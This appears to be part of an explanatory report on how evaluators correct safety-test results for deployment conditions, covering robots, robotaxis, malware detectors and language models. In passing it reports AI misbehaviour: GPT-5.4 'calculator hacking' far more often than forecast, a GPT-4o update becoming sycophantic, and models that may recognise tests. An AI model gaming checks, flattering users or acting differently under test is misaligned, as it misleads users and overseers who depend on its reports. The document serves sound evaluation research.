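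The cases also use measures too different to average sensibly. The share of malware that the detector missed rose by 78 percentage points, or about 17-fold, from the sandbox to real computers. GPT-5.4's calculator hacking was about 21 times as common as forecast, which is a larger ratio but a difference of only 0.03 percentage points. The robot studies measure success at tasks, which may be a poor measure of harm.

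Robotaxi crash rates are evidence against the claim that safety margins erode in deployment. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, and there is no sign that they lost this advantage when the safety drivers left. Undercounting of Waymo's crashes probably doesn't explain the result, because a general undercount should have lowered the rates of different crash types by similar amounts. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Their advantage was larger in the crashes they had more control over. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) likewise reports 85% fewer crashes involving no other vehicle.

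However, IIHS compared the cars with human drivers, not with a crash rate Waymo had forecast from its own tests. The study is good evidence that the fleet had a safety margin in ordinary driving, but it can't show how accurately Waymo had measured that margin beforehand.

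## How evaluators can correct a test result

An evaluator who knows how a test differs from deployment can sometimes correct the test's result instead of building a better test. The easiest correction requires only data on how often each kind of situation comes up in use. Other corrections require trials in real conditions, and some checks are possible only once people are using the system.

### Reweighting to the field's case mix

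Reweighting keeps the test's failure rate for each kind of situation but weights those rates by how often each situation occurs in deployment. In the earlier worked example, this raised the estimate from 0.29% to 0.67%. The estimate was still below the true rate of 1.27% because the test also lacked fidelity.

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) sets out the two assumptions behind such a score. Cases of the same kind must turn out the same way in the test and in deployment, and every kind that occurs in deployment must have had some chance of appearing in the test. The first assumption is easier to defend if the evaluator sorts cases into narrower kinds, since a "hard" case in deployment may be harder than a "hard" case in the test. But narrower kinds each contain fewer test cases.

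Reweighting also makes a result less precise when the corrected rate depends heavily on a few cases. Suppose the test in the example had 1,000 cases, of which 100 were hard. Reweighting triples the influence of those 100 and raises the standard error from 0.17 to 0.43 percentage points. A rough 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from zero to 1.5%, so the evaluator can't conclude that the rate is below the 1% limit. With 300 hard cases, the same share as in the field, the standard error would be 0.26 points, and with 500 it would be 0.21. A test with a larger share of hard cases than the field can therefore give a more precise corrected estimate than one that matches the field's case mix, as long as the evaluator knows that mix.

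Evaluators often have poor knowledge of how frequently each situation occurs in deployment. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) compares American crash databases with a study that recorded ordinary drivers in their own cars. The crash rate in the driving study was about ten times the rate of non-fatal crashes in the databases, probably because many minor crashes are never reported to the police. An evaluator who takes frequencies from the wrong source could give a situation ten times too much or too little weight.

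Evaluators can also correct the case mix before the test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a driving simulator in which other drivers make mistakes with set probabilities. An optimisation program adjusts these probabilities until each type of crash is about as common in the simulator as in real crash statistics. The program assumes that the number of crashes a mistake causes is proportional to the mistake's probability. This holds only for small changes, so the program adjusts the probabilities over several rounds.

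### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

If the simulator itself is wrong, a small set of paired trials can measure its average error. The evaluator adds this error to the result of a much larger set of simulations:

corrected failure rate = simulated failure rate + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

Evaluators can correct a test result with **prediction-powered inference**, counting each failure as 1 and each success as 0. Astronomers can use the same method to count spiral galaxies by having people label a few images and a computer label the rest.

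Suppose a robot fails in 5% of 2,000 simulated trials. In 100 paired trials, it fails 12 times in reality and 6 times in simulation. The simulator understates the failure rate by 6 percentage points on average, so the corrected estimate is 11%. Its precision depends on whether the simulator fails in the same trials as the real robot:

| Simulated failures that also happened in reality | Corrected estimate | 95% interval | Number of real trials that would be as precise alone |
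|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 11% | 6% to 16% | about 180 |
| 4 of 6 | 11% | 5% to 17% | about 107 |
| 1 of 6 | 11% | 3% to 19% | about 67 |

The 100 real trials alone would give an estimate of 12%, with an interval of 6% to 18%. With four shared failures, 2,000 simulations add about as much information as seven more real trials. With one shared failure, about the number expected by chance, the evaluator would do better to ignore the simulator. Running more simulations barely helps, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs.

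In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues tested a version called SureSim on a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as grasping the object. Each estimate used 60 paired results.

| Policy | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
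|---|---|---|
| Trained to put a tomato on a plate, tested on other objects | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0, a general-purpose policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | none |

The last two rows differ only in whether they include the hardest starting position. The simulator apparently predicted that this position would be harder than the others, but it couldn't predict which objects would cause trouble in the easier ones. So a simulator that seems useful over a wide range of conditions may be useless for a narrower question.

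Badithela and colleagues made the simulator more informative with little extra effort. They ran each simulated trial from 20 slightly different positions and averaged the scores, so that one lucky or unlucky run mattered less. Simulating additional objects also helped, but only up to a point. With π0 and four starting positions, increasing the number of additional simulations from 5,000 to 50,000 gave SureSim little further benefit.

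The method's guarantee requires the paired cases and the additional simulated ones to come from the same population. In SureSim's robot experiments, the paired objects were the researchers' own, while the additional ones came from a large digital collection. They removed digital objects with no real counterpart, but the two sets still weren't random samples from the same population. The protocol in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), another robotics study, draws all the cases first and then picks some at random for real trials. This is safer if every case can be set up on a real table.

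The paired cases should also have the same mix as the cases seen in deployment. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) tests these methods on language models that stand in for survey respondents. When the mix of people changed, intervals from a common version of paired correction contained the true value 73% of the time instead of the intended 95%. A method that also reweighted the data did so about 96% of the time when its statistical models were right, but 1% of the time when they were wrong. An evaluator can combine paired correction with reweighting, but using a bad model of the case mix may be worse than not reweighting at all.

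Evaluators also cannot apply one system's correction to another. In *SimFoundry*'s dish-stacking task, three policies did 66, 36 and 40 percentage points better on the real robot than in simulation. Adding the first policy's 66 points to the second policy's simulated score of 64% would give a success rate of 130%.

Even for one system, an average correction can hide a dangerous situation. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) argues for reporting how the simulator's error varies between situations. An average error of 6 points could mean 6 points everywhere, or 60 points in a tenth of situations and none in the rest. In the second case, restricting the system's use is a better response than correcting the average.

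### Betting on the next real trial

Paired correction works best with a simulator that closely matches reality. Chen, Mahboob and Weng, in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, propose a method that can use simulators of a different robot, or even made-up probability distributions. It treats each real trial as a bet:

1. Before the trial, a bank of simulators predicts whether the result will be above or below the running estimate.
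2. The program places a bet between 0 and 1. It bets more when the predicted difference is large and less when results vary a lot.
3. After the trial, the result enters the average with the bet as its weight, and simulators that have predicted well gain influence over later bets.

The final estimate is the average of the results weighted by their bets, Σ(bet × result) / Σ(bet). If all the bets are equal, this is the ordinary average. Unequal bets can reduce the effect of noisy results but can also bias the estimate, so the method helps only if the reduction in noise outweighs the added bias.

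The program also keeps a running score called wealth, which starts at 1, grows after correct bets and shrinks after wrong ones. If the simulators have no predictive value, the chance of ending with a wealth of 20 or more is at most 5%. High wealth is evidence that the simulators have predictive value, but it doesn't give the probability that the estimate beats the ordinary average.

Chen and colleagues had a robot arm move a bucket to a target and measured how far off it was. They took the average of 119 trials as the true value and compared it with estimates from runs of 30 consecutive trials. Most of their banks of made-up distributions gave better estimates than the ordinary average, especially later in the run, but a deliberately skewed bank didn't. This is fairly weak evidence, because the 90 runs overlapped heavily and came from the same 119 trials that supplied the true value. The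 paper also reports accuracy rather than the number of trials saved, so its results aren't comparable with SureSim's 20% to 25% saving.

*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026), a later note, is more useful for safety testing because it produces an interval instead of a single estimate. The tester bets against every possible value of the failure rate and discards the values against which the bets win too much. To test a value of 1%, the tester might start with a wealth of 1 and multiply it by 10.9 after each failure and by 0.9 after each success. If the true rate is 1%, the wealth stays the same on average, since 0.01 × 10.9 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 1, and the chance of its ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. Two failures in the first ten trials would raise it to about 51, so the tester could rule out 1% at 95% confidence.

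Testers like to look at results as they come in. If they check an ordinary 95% interval ten times during a long test, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of those intervals misses the true value. Chen and Weng's interval stays valid even if the tester checks after every trial and stops at any point. A bad simulator makes the interval wider but doesn't invalidate it. The method still assumes that the real trials are independent and that the failure rate stays constant, and so far Chen and Weng have demonstrated it only on synthetic examples.

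### Estimating rare harms

None of this helps much with very rare failures. If a system fails once in 10,000 trials, 100 paired trials have about a 1% chance of including a real failure.

One remedy is to test dangerous cases more often than they occur, then reduce their weight in the result. This is **importance sampling**, and each case gets the weight

weight = probability of the case in the field / probability of the case in the test

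*Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) considers a car that changes lanes in front of a self-driving one, and takes the frequency of each combination of distance and closing speed from human driving data. Combinations that lead to a crash have a frequency close to zero, so 100 cases drawn at their natural frequencies contain hardly any of them.

For a language model, the rare event may be an unusual reply to an ordinary request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) steer a model to create an unsafe version, collect that version's replies, and weight each reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If 100 of the unsafe version's 500 replies are harmful, and the original was 2,000 times less likely to write each of those 100, the estimated risk for the original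 is (100 / 2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. An ordinary sample of 500 replies from the original would probably have contained no harmful ones.

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request and found that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for similar accuracy. This check is weakest for the rarest harms, because even 10,000 samples contain few or none of them. The method requires access to the model's weights, so most outsiders can't use it on commercial models. It also relies on another model to classify replies as harmful. If the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harm that the original does produce, the estimate will usually be too low.

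Small changes in wording can matter more than this statistical error. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the tested model. For one request, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when people ask for the same thing in their own words.

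Evaluators can also extrapolate from the worst cases they have seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, first estimate the probability *p* that each test request produces a given harmful output. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests rises. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to predict floods, suggests that −ln *p* for the worst request should shrink by about the same factor with every tenfold increase in requests. The first two rows of this invented example are measurements, and the other two are forecasts:

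| Number of requests | −ln *p* for the worst request | *p* for the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across more test sizes, it was that close 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even a forecast that was off by a large factor was often close in absolute terms.

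More reassuringly, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. But a line through ten points depends heavily on which requests happened to be in the test. The forecasts also extended to at most 1,000 times the size of the test, and a popular chatbot gets far more traffic than that.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers extrapolation better for predicting when rare failures will appear at scale, and its own sampling method better for estimating the probability of one particular event. Angell and colleagues combined the two, using their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst results in the other 70% with good accuracy. This was an easy test, though, because both groups contained rewordings of the same 309 requests. Jones and colleagues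 likewise assume that people will send the same kinds of requests after release as before, which would not hold if attackers adapted to the model.

### Checking the correction in use

A developer can test a correction by recording a forecast before release and scoring it afterwards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues suggest publishing both the forecasts and the results in the reports that accompany new models. Scoring takes considerable work, since OpenAI's graders had to read hundreds of thousands of conversations, and publishing the results also reveals which of a company's forecasts were wrong.

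With **silent running**, a new system receives real inputs alongside the current one, but nobody acts on its output. Kaya and colleagues did something similar when they ran malware detectors on traces from customers' computers without blocking any programs. This revealed the drop from 95% to 17% at no risk to customers. But customers get no benefit from a better system while it runs silently, and in this case the developer might have to wait a year for reliable labels. Silent running also suits detectors better than cars or agents. If a silent driving program would have turned left but the car went straight, nobody can observe what would have happened after the turn.

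A **staged release** lets the new system act for only a few users at first. The developer sets limits in advance for when to expand and when to stop. Suppose the highest tolerable failure rate is 1%, and the developer will expand after 1,000 uses only if there have been at most four failures. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 3% chance of passing. A system that fails only 0.5% of the time should pass, but it will be held back more than half the time. With 10,000 uses and a limit of 81 failures, the better system would almost always pass, and the worse one would still pass only about 3% of the time. However, even the better system would fail about 50 times in this longer first stage, instead of about five.

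If the developer checks the results daily, the limits have to allow for repeated checks, as Chen and Weng's intervals do. Jones and colleagues suggest another kind of limit, where a developer could track the highest probability of harm in any request so far and forecast how much longer the release can continue at low risk. They haven't tested this on a live service.

California requires self-driving car companies to get separate permits for testing and deployment, so they expand in stages. But a stage doesn't protect anyone if the developer doesn't measure the relevant harm. OpenAI, for example, didn't measure sycophancy before releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

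The crudest correction is a **safety factor** based on past gaps between failure rates in tests and in use. If earlier systems failed up to three times as often in use as in tests, the developer multiplies the next system's test failure rate by three. The developer doesn't have to know what causes the gap, but does need a record of comparable gaps.

The size of the factor can vary widely. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) tests software that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from images. The researchers used 1,000 synthetic images to calculate error margins that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The margins had to be 1.2 to 13 times as large to achieve this on real images. If a spacecraft must stay outside a sphere around another one, making the radius 13 times as large increases the volume about 2,200-fold, which could rule out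 the manoeuvre. A small factor doesn't always mean the original margin was useful, because some of the margins that needed little enlargement were already too wide.

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 raise the same problem. Multiplying them by four would have covered the underestimates for extremism, emotional reliance and fabricated facts. A factor of 21 would have been needed to cover calculator hacking, and that would have made almost every other forecast far too pessimistic.

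A developer with enough data from earlier models can fit a curve instead of using a single correction factor. Williams and colleagues did this for Challenging Prompts, whose raw scores greatly overstate real failure rates. For each kind of disallowed content, they fitted a line relating earlier models' test scores to their real rates, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. The corrected test was competitive with deployment simulation, which was more accurate in six of the nine categories. But each line was fitted to at most three earlier models, and the relation can change if a new model gets better at recognising the test.

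### Failures that nobody has sampled

The main objection to all these methods is that they can correct only for failures someone has had a chance to observe. Reweighting accounts for how often each situation occurs, but it cannot supply a failure rate that nobody has measured. Paired trials measure the simulator's error only in the situations tried, and evaluators who apply a safety factor assume that the next surprise will be no worse than the last. A corrected number may even be more dangerous than a raw one if it leads people to think the problem has been dealt with.

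Evaluators can search for unknown failures instead of waiting for them. *TeraSim* (2025) simulates ordinary traffic in which dangerous situations can arise unscripted. In about 6,000 runs, the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, crashed about once every 240 miles, or about 2,000 times the human rate. But the simulator can produce only events that its traffic model allows, and it gave the planner perfect information about its surroundings. A search like this would not have found Waymo's flooded-road fault unless someone had thought to include floods.

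Evaluators can also allow for kinds of cases that the test didn't include. In the example with easy and hard cases, suppose 0.5% of field cases are of untested kinds. If the system fails all of them, the reweighted failure rate rises from 0.67% to about 1.17%, which is over the limit. If only 0.2% are of untested kinds, the worst case is about 0.87%, which is within the limit. This bound doesn't account for fidelity, but evaluators don't have to guess how the system would handle the untested cases.

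The evaluator still has to estimate how common cases of unseen kinds are. The Good-Turing rule, named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, bases this estimate on the kinds that have come up exactly once. If 10,000 logged cases include 20 such kinds, about 20 in 10,000 future cases, or 0.2%, should be of a kind not yet in the log. A test that covers every kind in the log would miss about 0.2% of future cases. The rule works only if people sort the cases sensibly and deployment conditions don't change. For example, someone who filed flooded roads under "wet roads" would have counted them as covered.

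The last option is to accept that some failures will be unexpected and limit the harm they can do. A developer can restrict a system to the conditions covered by the test, expand in stages and keep the old version ready. This protects people even if nobody predicts the failure, but it slows the release of safe systems. It also depends on recognising unfamiliar conditions in time, which Waymo failed to do in Atlanta despite its flood restrictions.
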